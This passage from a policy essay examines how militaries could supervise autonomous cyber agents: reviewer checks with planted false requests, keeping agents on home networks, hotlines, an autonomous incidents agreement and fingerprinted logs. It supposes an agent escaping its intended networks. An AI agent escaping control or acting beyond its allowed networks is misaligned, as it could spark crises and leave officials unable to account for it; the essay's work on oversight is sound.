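Reviewers should make better judgments if they receive fewer requests and have more time for each. The military could also mix in false requests to see whether reviewers reject them, much as airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. For the most serious actions, a second person could examine the original evidence before seeing the agent's conclusion. These measures are plausible, but no experiment has yet shown how much they would help officers who supervise cyber agents.

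#### Rivals cannot verify the rule

A rival has little reason to believe a promise that American agents act autonomously only on American networks. Software is easy to copy and change, and Biddle reported that the Army is also seeking agents for offensive missions. Inspectors could not verify the promise by reading the code, because a new instruction could change an agent's behavior a minute later.

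This objection is correct, but most of the rule's benefit does not depend on trust. An agent that never enters a Chinese military network cannot cause a crisis there, whatever Beijing believes about it. The lack of verification matters more when something goes wrong. If an agent escapes, or a Chinese system fails for an unrelated reason during a crisis, officials in Beijing may suspect a deliberate attack, and the United States would need a way to explain itself.

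### Hotlines and an agreement on incidents

Hotlines address premises 3 and 4, which a military's internal controls can affect only indirectly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use their existing nuclear communication links for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used one of these links in October 2016 to send a warning about election interference.

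A hotline call takes minutes at best, and officials first need to know what their own agent has done. OpenAI didn't detect the Hugging Face intrusion until six days after it ended. A hotline therefore works best alongside the other controls. Keeping agents inside the defender's own networks prevents a fast exchange of attacks, and an independent log lets officials give an accurate account of what their agent did.

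States could agree in advance on what to tell each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum where states share information about military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. The agreement would cover autonomous ships and aircraft as well as software, while Szarejko and Arquilla's channel would cover cyber accidents of any kind.

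Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. These commitments show that rivals can discuss the dangers of automation without first settling their other disputes, although neither sets up a procedure for handling a runaway cyber agent.

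For cyber agents, the reporting state would have to identify the affected machines, say when the agent entered and explain how to remove it. It would also want to prove that it had not invented its account afterward. It could regularly give a neutral party a digital fingerprint of the agent's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the log. This would prove that the log had not changed since then, but not that it was accurate.

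Reporting an accident would mean admitting to a secret operation, so states would probably do it only when they expected the victim to find out anyway or feared a dangerous reaction. An explanation is most useful in those cases, but the other side has to be willing to listen. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular meetings about minor incidents, like those the American and Soviet navies held every year, would give officials some practice before they had to explain a serious one.
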